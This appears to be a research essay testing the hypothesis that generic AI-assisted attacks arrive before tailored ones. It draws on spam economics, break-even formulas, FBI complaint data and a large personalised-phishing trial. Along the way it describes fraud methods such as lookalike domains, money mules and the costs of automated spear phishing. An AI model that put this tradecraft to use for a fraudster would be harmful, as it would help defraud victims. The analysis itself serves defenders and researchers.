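# Predicting which AI misuse arrives first from the knowledge it requires

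## What the hypothesis claims and how it could be wrong

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for instance through fraud, blackmail or hacking. Offenders have taken up some forms of it much faster than others, and it would help to know the order in advance. One hypothesis is that attacks requiring almost no knowledge of the victim come first, and that attackers turn to tailored attacks as facts about each victim become easier to collect. Nobody seems to have set out the whole hypothesis in one place. Security researchers have argued for the second part in some detail, and the first part mostly follows from their explanation of why attackers have so far favored mass attacks.

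### Two emails

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale. They sent their own advertisements for a made-up online pharmacy through a network of hijacked computers that real spammers were using. Almost 350 million messages over 26 days brought 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million emails. At that rate, a spam email to a million people would most likely sell nothing, but the sender needs to know only their addresses.

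In business email compromise, a fraudster sends an email posing as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or data. For example, an email to one clerk in an accounts department might name the clerk's manager, refer to a genuine invoice and ask for payment into a new bank account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* (2024) describes a case from October 2020. A fraudster's accomplices got into the email between two companies, and he learned that one had just billed the other for more than a million dollars. He set up an email address for the supplier's president, using a domain one letter different from the real one. He then wrote to the customer that the supplier had changed banks, and the customer paid.

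He had to know which two companies traded with each other, that the work was finished and the bill unpaid, and whose name would persuade the recipient to write that message. According to the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, a warning that draws on complaints up to May 2016, senders also know who handles wire transfers in the firm and by what procedure. They ask for sums close to the firm's normal ones, and some of their messages have coincided with the travel dates of the executive they impersonate.

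The spam is a generic attack, in which the attacker uses one message or method unchanged on many targets. The invoice fraud is a tailored attack, which the attacker adapts to one target.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The claim that the fraudster needed more "domain knowledge" than the spammer is ambiguous, because "domain knowledge" can mean three things. Target-specific knowledge consists of facts about a particular victim, organisation or audience, such as a person's job, relatives, voice or files. Technical knowledge is expertise in a field, such as software security or virology, and is the same whoever the target is. Practical skill, such as laboratory technique or money laundering, is something people learn by doing, and it is hard to pass on in text.

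One test that helps tell them apart is to change the victim and ask what the attacker has to learn again. An invoice fraudster who targets a new company has to learn its invoices, names and payment habits. The lookalike address works as before, and so does the method of getting the money away, which in the 2020 case meant cryptocurrency, cashier's checks and further wire transfers. The FBI also describes money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their own accounts and pass them on, sometimes without knowing what they are part of. Running a network of mules is a practical skill that research on the victim can't replace.

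Blackmailing someone over an affair requires knowing a lot about the target but little about anything else. Growing a dangerous pathogen takes virology and considerable laboratory skill but no facts about any individual. Some attacks need several kinds of knowledge at once. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* reports the view of one expert, Uzun, that attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and other infrastructure, require deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may lack. An attacker could understand these systems in general and still not know how a particular plant uses them.

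### What a model already knows

The distinction matters because a language model comes with a great deal of technical knowledge and very few facts about private people.

The training data contains many textbooks, manuals and forum posts on computer security. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), attackers used to need at least a grounding in computer science, which took years of study, whereas an AI can now coach a user through the steps. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes the same change as a growing gap between skill and ability. So-called script kiddies, who ran attack tools that others had written, could already do things they did not understand, and AI puts many more people in that position.

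Facts about individuals are different because many are rare in training data, and models learn rare facts poorly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, and the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that failures on rare facts persist even though scale has improved average performance.

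A mathematical result gives a reason to expect this. A fact is arbitrary if nothing else in the data allows anyone to work it out, as with a person's birthday. A model is calibrated if, roughly, its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model will invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of them occur once, about a fifth of the arbitrary facts the model generates will be false. The proof rests on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it, but another person's may appear in a single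 obituary. A model can learn to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but a fraudster who needs the fact still doesn't get it.

An invoice from last week is not in the training data, so the attacker, or an AI agent working for the attacker, has to find it. The developer trains technical knowledge into the model once for all its users, but target-specific knowledge has to be gathered again for each new victim.

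Learning about a target is becoming easier, though unevenly. Kim and colleagues built a group of cooperating AI agents that searches the web for personal details. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. An attacker can use these details to contact someone but can learn little from them about what that person would believe. A manager's name is often on a public website, but the unpaid invoice in the 2020 case was in a private mailbox, which the accomplices had to get into before anyone could read about it. Easier access to public facts may therefore help a lot with some tailored attacks and hardly at all with others.

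### The two claims

The first half of the hypothesis, the ordering claim, is that misuse needing little target-specific knowledge arrives first. Investigators' accounts give it some loose support. Wisniewski, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, says that in many cases AI merely "broadens the head of the arrow" and does not sharpen the tip. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's misuse reports, in which offenders often add AI to methods they already had.

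This is weaker support than it looks, because an old method can also be a tailored one. The U.S. Department of Justice says a Lithuanian man took more than $100 million from two large technology companies between 2013 and 2015 by posing as a hardware manufacturer. By 2016 the FBI knew of 22,143 victims of business email compromise. A criminal who adds a chatbot to this kind of fraud is using an old method and tailoring the attack at the same time.

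A tailored misuse that became routine before its generic counterpart, meaning an attack with the same channel and aim, would count against the ordering claim. For example, the counterpart of a phone call in the cloned voice of the victim's daughter is a call in which a synthetic voice reads the same script to everyone. Without this restriction, the claim is easy to refute and not very interesting. Spreading a pathogen requires no facts about individual victims, so target-specific knowledge alone would place it among the earliest misuses, but the need for virology and laboratory skill delays it. The ordering claim is plausible only when the other two kinds of knowledge are roughly equal. Because a defender of the claim could explain away any awkward case by finding some other difference between the two attacks, researchers have to fix the pairs before looking at the dates.

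The second half of the hypothesis, the shift claim, is that misuse moves from generic to tailored attacks as target-specific knowledge takes less time and money to gather. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, argues that spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one recipient, does not scale while a person has to spend hours or days researching each victim, so it pays only against high-value targets. A model might do the same research in minutes or hours for a small fraction of the cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extend the argument to other attacks. They argue that attackers have had to choose between attacking many targets and tailoring attacks to each one, and may soon be able to do both. Brundage and colleagues forecast something similar in 2018. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization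 of Cyber Offense* (May 2026) warns smaller firms that they no longer need to be valuable targets to receive a credible story written around them.

Two observations would count against the shift claim. First, facts about victims could become much easier to get while the tailored share of attacks stayed flat, which would suggest that something else, perhaps the work of moving the money, was the real limit. Second, the tailored share could rise where the facts had not become any easier to get, for example because spam filters had got better at catching identical messages. The trend would then match the hypothesis, but the cause would be different. Both tests use the share of attacks that are tailored rather than the number, because the number would rise even without a shift if AI made every kind of attack more common.

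Either claim can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, if tailored voice fraud came first, the ordering claim is wrong about voice fraud, but email could still be moving from generic to tailored.

### When has a misuse arrived?

The meaning of "arrives first" depends on which of three dates counts as arrival. A misuse is demonstrated when researchers publish evidence that an AI system can do it. The first documented case is the earliest on record in which a real offender did it. Routine use begins when many offenders do it as an ordinary part of their work. "Many" has no natural threshold, so this date is usually a range of years.

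Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question similarly into whether a system can serve a malicious purpose, how well it does so, and whether people use it for that purpose in practice. They stress that doing something once does not make a system a useful tool for it. They also consider frequency separately, because one terrorist asking a model about chemical weapons once is a very different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely.

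The choice of stage can reverse the order in which two misuses arrive. Suppose researchers demonstrate tailored email fraud in 2023 and generic email fraud in 2024, while criminals start using the generic version routinely in 2025 and the tailored one in 2027. Tailored fraud then comes first by date of demonstration and second by date of routine use. These dates are invented, but the pattern is likely, because researchers pick attacks that are worth publishing and do not need to make money from them. In 2023 Hazell had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 draft personalised phishing emails aimed at 600 British MPs, an experiment that *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises. A tailored attack was therefore demonstrated very early in the life of these models. Two years later *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cited developers'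 reports that offenders were using models for phishing and for research on victims, but reported no drastic increase in phishing attributed to such tools. By then there were documented cases, but no visible sign of routine use on a scale that changed the total amount of phishing.

Even when the stage is settled, the choice of measure can reverse the result. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, identifies those that involve AI. Phishing can serve as a rough proxy for generic attacks and business email compromise for tailored ones. The match is only rough because the report doesn't list spear phishing separately from other phishing.

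| 2025 complaints to the FBI | Phishing and spoofing | Business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints | 803 | 135 |
| Losses in those complaints | $10.3 million | $30.3 million |
| AI-related share of all complaints of the type | 0.42% | 0.55% |
| AI-related share of all losses of the type | 4.8% | 1.0% |

Phishing leads on the number of complaints and on the share of losses. Business email compromise leads on the amount lost and, narrowly, on the share of complaints. Someone could use this table to confirm or refute the ordering claim, depending on which measure they chose.

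The figures are also far too low. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI, and the FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The undercount is probably uneven, which would distort comparisons, because a victim may well notice an odd synthetic voice but has no way of noticing that a model wrote a fluent email. Goldstein and Sastry warn about this kind of bias, in which undetected cases differ systematically from recorded ones. The FBI also did not capture the AI label in 2023 or 2024, according to the report's comparison tables, so its figures cannot yet show a trend.

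### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the means already available, such as a search engine or existing attack software. An uplift evaluation measures this difference on a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it.

Uplift is also where the ordering claim looks most vulnerable. A model saves a spammer who sends the same text to a million people only the work of writing it once, but it could save hours per victim for a fraudster who researches each one. If offenders adopt AI where it saves them the most work, tailored misuse could come first even though it needs more knowledge. However, anyone with a chatbot could get the spam text written from late 2022 onwards. Researching a victim takes a system that can search, read and combine what it finds, and offenders had to wait longer for one that did this reliably and cheaply.

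## The economics of generic and tailored attacks

Most people take few precautions online, yet only a small fraction come to harm in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) gives an economic explanation. An attacker who has to work on each victim separately can reach very few people, and most people have too little to make the work profitable. The same reasoning explains why generic attacks have been so common, and it can be used to calculate when a tailored attack is profitable.

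### Reach and value

Sending twice as many spam emails costs hardly any more, whereas researching twice as many targets by hand takes twice as long. Herley calls attacks like spam scalable, and attacks that take effort for each target non-scalable. In both cases, the attacker's income is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it (the yield), times the average amount taken from each victim.

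A generic attack can reach far more people than a tailored one for the same money. The pharmacy spam that Kanich and colleagues studied brought in about $2,800 from 350 million emails. Herley calculates that if the campaign had only broken even, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could have reached 386 people on the same budget, about 900,000 times fewer than the spammer. To earn as much, the tailored attacker needs a far higher yield, far richer victims, or some of both.

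Herley doubts that a higher yield is enough to make tailored attacks worthwhile. He cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for spear phishing, only 4.5 times as many. This comparison slightly understates the potential advantage of tailoring, because a generic method that already works on 16% of people leaves little room for improvement. The pharmacy spam had a far lower yield, and he concedes that this gives a skilled attacker an opportunity. He still thinks tailoring is a bad business, because competition from automated attacks keeps reducing what each victim is worth.

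The remaining strategy is to target richer victims, which works only if a few people have much more to steal than everyone else and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated, and Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. Identifying the wealthy can be harder. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), which reports his talk on the paper, attackers often have little idea what a particular system is worth, and finding out takes time. An attacker may therefore need target-specific knowledge both to choose a target and to deceive it.

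Some of this knowledge would help an attacker but is not worth collecting. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Personalising every email would earn a spammer very little. If it had raised the yield of the pharmacy spam 4.5 times, it would have been worth an extra 0.002 to 0.003 cents per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalised email with a language model at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That is trivial for someone trying to get into a company's accounts, but it is around a hundred times what personalisation would be worth to someone selling pills to one recipient in twelve million.

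### Why scammers send unconvincing emails

Some attacks take little work to start but a lot to finish. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website mentioned Nigeria, and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. Mentioning Nigeria seems an odd choice, since many people associate the country with this scam.

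He argues that the absurd story saves the scammer work. People who would have recognized the scam halfway through ignore the email at once, and those who do reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would bring more replies and probably more victims, but also so many fruitless conversations that the scammer would earn less overall.

The arithmetic is simple. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with someone who does not pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

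d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone profits only if the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. The scammer's returns also fall disproportionately as people who would pay become rarer. In one of Herley's worked examples, their share of the population falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, but a scammer using the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer of them. The scammer now skips two-thirds of the people who would have paid, because they look too much like people who wouldn't. Herley infers all this from the wording of the emails and a mathematical model, and scammers' own accounts might contradict it.

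The scam requires almost no target-specific knowledge, but persuading each victim takes a lot of time. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* therefore treats it as a scalable email campaign followed by non-scalable manipulation. This complicates the ordering claim, because an attack that needs few facts may still arrive late if it needs long conversations.

Language models make conversation, as well as research, cheaper. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that one scammer with a laptop would be able to run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, and could therefore use subtler stories that more people would believe. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, later measured the cost of scam conversations. Ten language models played sellers who offered free patio furniture and asked for a delivery fee in advance, and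 each model also played the buyers. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, compared with a full fee of $70.

Real buyers may be harder to persuade, and the 2.5 cents does not cover setting up accounts or collecting the money. But if C is close to this low, the scammer can afford to answer doubters and no longer needs an absurd story to keep them away. This helps generic scams at least as much as tailored ones. The sellers in Squire's test had no information about the buyer beforehand and responded to objections during the conversation, for example by offering to take half the fee now and half on delivery.

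### The break-even value

Carlini and colleagues put the attacker's problem in one line, adapted from earlier research on ransomware:

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of development

An exploit is a way of using a flaw in software, and developing one includes finding the flaw. By one estimate, if this costs even $1,000, the attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. Attackers therefore prefer popular software and methods that work on nearly everyone. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is one such method because almost everybody wants their files back. Each computer may hold something its owner would pay more to protect, but until recently a person had to search the computer to find it.

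This formula uses an average profit for all victims. To see when tailoring pays, consider a single target from whom a successful attack would bring in an amount v. Sending a generic attack to one more person costs almost nothing. If it succeeds with probability p_g, it earns p_g × v on average. A tailored attack succeeds with probability p_t but costs k in research and writing, so it earns p_t × v − k. Tailoring is the better choice when

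(p_t − p_g) × v > k

Dividing by the difference in probabilities gives the break-even value, above which tailoring an attack to a target pays for itself:

v* = k / (p_t − p_g)

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) finds that extra effort on an attack of any kind may not be worthwhile if it raises the chance of success too slowly.

An invented example shows what happens as k falls. Suppose a generic attack works on 0.1% of people and a tailored one on 1%. Suppose also that people's value to the attacker follows a power law, so most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. Everyone is worth at least $50, and the share of people worth more than v dollars is (50/v) to the power 1.5.

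| Cost of tailoring (k) | Break-even value (v*) | People worth tailoring to | Share of all value they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,556 | 0.09% | 9.5% |
| $5 | $556 | 2.7% | 30% |
| $0.45 | $50 | everyone | 100% |

When a tailored attack costs $50 per target, fewer than one person in a thousand is worth attacking. A tenfold fall in the cost multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by about 32, and at 45 cents everyone is worth attacking. This is the reasoning behind the claimed shift from generic to tailored attacks, and it suggests that the shift could be quite sudden if the value of targets is distributed in this way.

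Here, k is the whole cost of tailoring an attack. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports a cost of a fraction of a cent, but that covers only generating the email from details the attacker already has. If the useful fact is in a private mailbox, k also includes the cost of getting into the mailbox.

The result depends just as much on how well tailoring works. If the tailored attack succeeded on 0.2% of people instead of 1%, the break-even value at a cost of $5 would be $5,000, and only 0.1% of people would be worth tailoring to. If tailoring didn't raise the success rate at all, it wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone, however rich. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of spear phishing written by language models, raises the question of when more information about the target makes a message convincing and when it makes the message less credible. AI may also improve the generic attack. If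 better writing raised its success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of people worth tailoring to at $5 would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%.

The formula undervalues tailoring in one respect, because it assumes that generic and tailored attacks bring in the same amount when they succeed. The fraudster in the 2020 invoice case could ask for more than a million dollars because he knew the customer owed that much. Someone sending the same request to every company would have had to guess the amount and would probably have asked for much less.

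### Why rich targets may come first

An attacker who wants to use a new technique may first have to build or buy a tool. The tool's cost, F, is the same whether the attacker uses it on one person or a million.

An attacker can recover a high F by making a small profit from each of many people or a large profit from each of a few. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that up-front costs force attackers to work at scale unless they have specific high-profit targets in mind. Suppose F is $100,000 in the invented example. The average person is worth $150, so a generic attack earns 15 cents per person and has to reach about 670,000 people to recover the cost. A tailored attack can recover it, on average, from ten targets worth a little over $1 million each.

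If the tool cannot yet reach 670,000 people cheaply, perhaps because each use needs a skilled operator or a lot of computing power, its first users will go after the ten rich targets. Generic use will follow only when the tool is cheaper, so in this case the economics that explains mass attacks implies the opposite of the ordering claim.

The averages don't show how risky these attacks are, however. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 90% chance of getting nothing. Herley makes a similar point about small budgets. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. Early users of an expensive tool would need a lot of money, or a much better chance of success than 1%.

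According to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), average ransomware payouts had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred high-profile targets to large numbers of victims. The paper also describes a prototype in which a language model carries out an attack from start to finish for about $0.70, and predicts that such automation would make smaller victims profitable. This forecast rests on a prototype, but it implies that attackers would target rich victims first and others later.

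There is better evidence that fixed costs hold back mass attackers. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested a model of how mass attackers behave on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. Because a new exploit is expensive to develop, mass attackers keep using an old one until it no longer brings in enough money. They seldom build their own exploits and usually take them from a shared pool, for instance by buying them on underground markets. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the risk from web attacks was limited to about 100 of 50,000 reported vulnerabilities. Groups that pursue a few valuable targets may instead study a target at length and build the whole attack around it.

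A new technique could therefore begin with specialists and spread to mass attackers once somebody sells it cheaply or gives it away. Early voice-clone fraud may have spread like this. Phishing emails differed because a public chatbot could write them, so F was close to zero. The ordering claim should be most reliable where ordinary, widely available AI is enough for the attack, and least reliable where the attacker needs an expensive tool.

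### Motives, money and competition

Break-even values matter only to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues limit their argument to these attackers and list other motives, including curiosity, ideology, spying and national security. A stalker, or a government pursuing a dissident, will tailor an attack to someone with nothing worth stealing. Such misuse could arrive early even while tailoring is expensive.

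For attackers who do want money, getting hold of it can be the hardest part. As Herley puts it, "Rich does not mean viable". Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule to send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can make one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits password theft, since stealing the passwords is easy.

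If turning each success into cash costs m, the break-even value becomes m + k / (p_t − p_g). Suppose m is $500 in the invented example. With tailoring at 45 cents, the break-even value rises from $50 to $550, and the share of people worth tailoring to drops from everyone to 2.7%. The break-even value cannot fall below m, however cheap research on victims becomes. If AI does little to help criminals move money, the shift to tailored attacks could stall well before it reaches ordinary people.

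Defenders can make this bottleneck worse. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents pose as victims to learn which accounts a scammer uses. In its simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the apparent victims. Decoys waste the scammer's time, which matters less if an AI does the talking. They also expose accounts that banks can then shut down, and automating the conversation doesn't replace those accounts.

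The formula also omits the risk of arrest. Herley assumes this risk is negligible for internet attackers, which may be reasonable for someone who takes small sums from strangers abroad. A company that loses a million dollars has more reason to press for an investigation, and the fraudster in the 2020 case went to prison. But Herley points out that mass attacks are very visible, so they alert defenders and attract imitators.

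In a talk on the same subject, Herley noted that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each. If tailoring became cheap for everyone, many attackers would research the same people, and v would fall along with k. Someone who received several well-researched payment requests a week might stop trusting any of them, which would also lower p_t.

Success rates also depend on what defenders do. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) considers an attacker trying to break through several layers of defence. Repeating one method rarely helps, because defences that stop it once will usually stop it every time. AI could make every attempt different. But if each layer fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, one extra layer offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, and about 16 offset a millionfold increase.

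Attackers have a reason to vary their attacks even when they know nothing about the target. A spammer could have a language model reword the same offer a million times to get past filters, and no two recipients would see the same text. Anyone who tested the shift claim by counting unique messages would mistake this variation for tailoring.

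## Phishing: from mass email to messages written for one person

Phishing is a fairly direct test of the ordering claim, because generic and tailored attacks reach victims through the same channel and one chatbot can write both. Some researchers have estimated how much of criminals' email comes from language models. Others have sent harmless phishing emails to thousands of people to measure how many more click when the email is tailored to them.

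### Who writes the emails

It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a particular email. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. They calibrated the detectors on AI-written emails they had generated themselves and on malicious emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those older emails, so any that a detector labels as AI-written is a false alarm.

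All three detectors showed attackers' use of models growing after ChatGPT came out. By a conservative estimate from the most precise detector, models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise emails by April 2025.

AI was writing half of spam, which requires no knowledge of the recipient, but only about one in seven business email compromise messages, which require a lot. The ordering claim predicts this difference. If offenders had adopted AI first where it saved the most work per victim, AI's share should have been higher in business email compromise.

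Part of the gap may come from the method, though, because a detector has little text to judge in a short email. A fraudster may open with a single line asking whether the recipient is at their desk. The team could use the older emails to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, but to measure how many AI-written emails it misses, they had to use emails they had generated, which may not resemble what criminals send. Still, for the two true shares to be equal, a detector that caught all the AI-written spam would have to miss 73% of the AI-written business email compromise, so short emails probably explain only some of the gap.

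The sample is also limited to one company's customers. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The sample includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so it leaves out any tailored emails that got past the company's filters. If AI helps some fraudsters write emails like that, the 14% is too low.

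The percentages are shares of emails, not of criminals, so a single spam operation that sends millions of messages can change the spam figure a lot, while a gang that writes to a few finance departments hardly affects the figure for business email compromise. The figures therefore show that AI-written spam is common, but not that most spammers use AI. The two categories also differ in purpose, since much spam is advertising and business email compromise is payment fraud. It would be fairer to compare generic and tailored emails that both try to steal a password.

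Another explanation for the gap has little to do with knowledge of the target. Hao and colleagues found attackers using models to produce several versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to marketers testing different wordings. Rewording helps a spammer get past filters but is of little use to a fraudster who writes to one accountant. Spam could have come first for this reason even if tailoring messages had taken no effort.

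The AI-written emails were more formal than those people wrote and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent. In Columbia Engineering's account of the study, Hao says that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies. A person may therefore have done all the research behind an AI-written invoice fraud. The 14% measures how often a model wrote the text of a tailored attack. It is very little evidence of whether models are doing the tailoring, which is what the shift claim is about.

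### A trial with 7,700 people

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, estimated that a hacker could use Anthropic's best model at the time to produce 1,000 tailored emails in under two hours for $10. He also gave an early version of the argument for a shift from mass email to tailored messages, that cheaper emails would make it worthwhile to tailor attacks to less valuable targets. He generated emails for British MPs but never sent them, so he did not measure how well they worked.

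*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of personalisation during security training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The study's software searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and used the summary to write an email, often a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. It found public information about 4,010 of 7,741 employees.

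Models tailored emails to 3,310 of these people. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing tailored emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email. Half got a fake password reset, based on one the university had used in earlier training, and half got a staff survey invitation that GPT-4o had written.

| Type of email | People sent it | Click rate |
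|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%, and it made little difference whether a person or a model had written them. Tailoring had a large effect, and the human expert was much better at it than the models. The expert's click rate is based on only 24 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

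The headline comparison, in which automatic tailoring almost triples the click rate, overstates the effect. Most of the people who got a generic email had no public information about them online, so the groups already differed. To control for this, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked. The 10.0% rate for automatic tailoring is a share of all emails sent, whereas the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for automatic tailoring is 10.4%. The gain is then about 4.5 percentage points instead of 6.1, and the click rate less than doubles. Some of this gain may also come from the email's topic, since a conference invitation may be more tempting than a password reset whoever receives it.

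More information about the target did not make the emails work better. The researchers split the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the software had written about them.

| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Generic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4 points |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 points |

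Tailored emails did almost no better than generic ones on the people the software had the most information about. The problem seems to be how the emails were written. When the models had only a few facts, they used them directly, but with many facts they paraphrased more and strayed further from the profile, so the email contained less that the recipient would recognise. Greater caution probably doesn't explain the result, because people with a large online presence clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, although each group in that comparison had fewer than 200 people and only 10 to 12 clicks.

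This may be a temporary weakness. The researchers ran small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) on their own hardware, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in an informal test. They also told staff a week in advance that phishing emails were coming, which probably lowered the click rates. For both reasons, they consider their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The emails bypassed the university's spam filter, but that probably mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

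Even so, the result complicates the shift claim, which assumes that the more an attacker knows about a target, the more it helps. In this trial, it was useful to know the target's name and research topic but not to have a long biography.

### What a click has to be worth

The break-even value of a success is the cost of tailoring divided by the increase in the success rate. If a click counts as a success, the paper's headline figures give a cost of $0.03 and a gain of 6.1 percentage points, so automatic tailoring pays when a click is worth more than about $0.49. If tailoring by hand costs $10 in labour, its gain of 20.3 points means that a click has to be worth about $49.

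The cost of 3 cents per email is $120 divided by 4,010 emails. About $100 of the $120 paid for 50 hours on a rented processor, and $20 paid for web searches. The introduction to the same paper gives a different budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each. At 4.5 cents and a gain of 4.5 points, the break-even value is $1.00. Neither figure includes the work of building the system, the cost of domain names, or the time the researchers spent checking the emails, four of which they removed as inappropriate.

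Most clicks on phishing links earn the attacker nothing, so the average click is worth only a fraction of the payoff from a successful attack. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) took $136 from industry estimates as the average payoff. They could find no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a successful attack, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. Those rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries, with a median of 2.35%, which makes a click worth between $0.82 and $10.74, or $3.20 at the median. These are rough guesses, since criminals' rates could be quite different.

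They also used average wages of $34.55 an hour in the United States and $2.25 worldwide, which provide a check on the $10 assumption. Seven minutes of work costs about $4 at the US wage and 26 cents at the worldwide wage.

| Who tailors the email | Cost per email | Gain | Break-even value of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, headline figures | $0.03 | 6.1 points | $0.49 |
| Models, higher cost and fairer comparison | $0.045 | 4.5 points | $1.00 |
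| Person, assumed labour cost | $10 | 20.3 points | $49 |
| Person, average US wage | $4.03 | 20.3 points | $20 |
| Person, average world wage | $0.26 | 20.3 points | $1.29 |

If a click is worth $3.20, automatic tailoring is clearly worthwhile, but paying people American wages to do the tailoring clearly isn't. If a click is worth only $0.82, the low estimate, automatic tailoring is worthwhile on the headline figures but not on the more cautious ones.

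The bottom row doesn't fit the usual story about AI well. If clicks are worth $3.20, someone who can write good phishing emails and would otherwise earn $2.25 an hour could have tailored them profitably without AI. People with that skill may be able to earn much more elsewhere. But the cost of labour may never have been the main obstacle to tailored phishing, in which case lowering it will change less than the shift claim suggests.

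A person writing by hand cannot reach many targets. Tailoring emails to 3,310 people would take 386 hours by hand, while the models in the trial produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one processor, and an attacker could rent more processors.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. That figure depends on what the attacker would otherwise be doing. They count 15 minutes of work for each generic email, although a mass attacker spends no extra time on an extra recipient. They estimate that an AI phishing system takes 260 hours to build, at a cost of $16,120, and that at the median conversion rate it would make a profit after about 9,900 targets.

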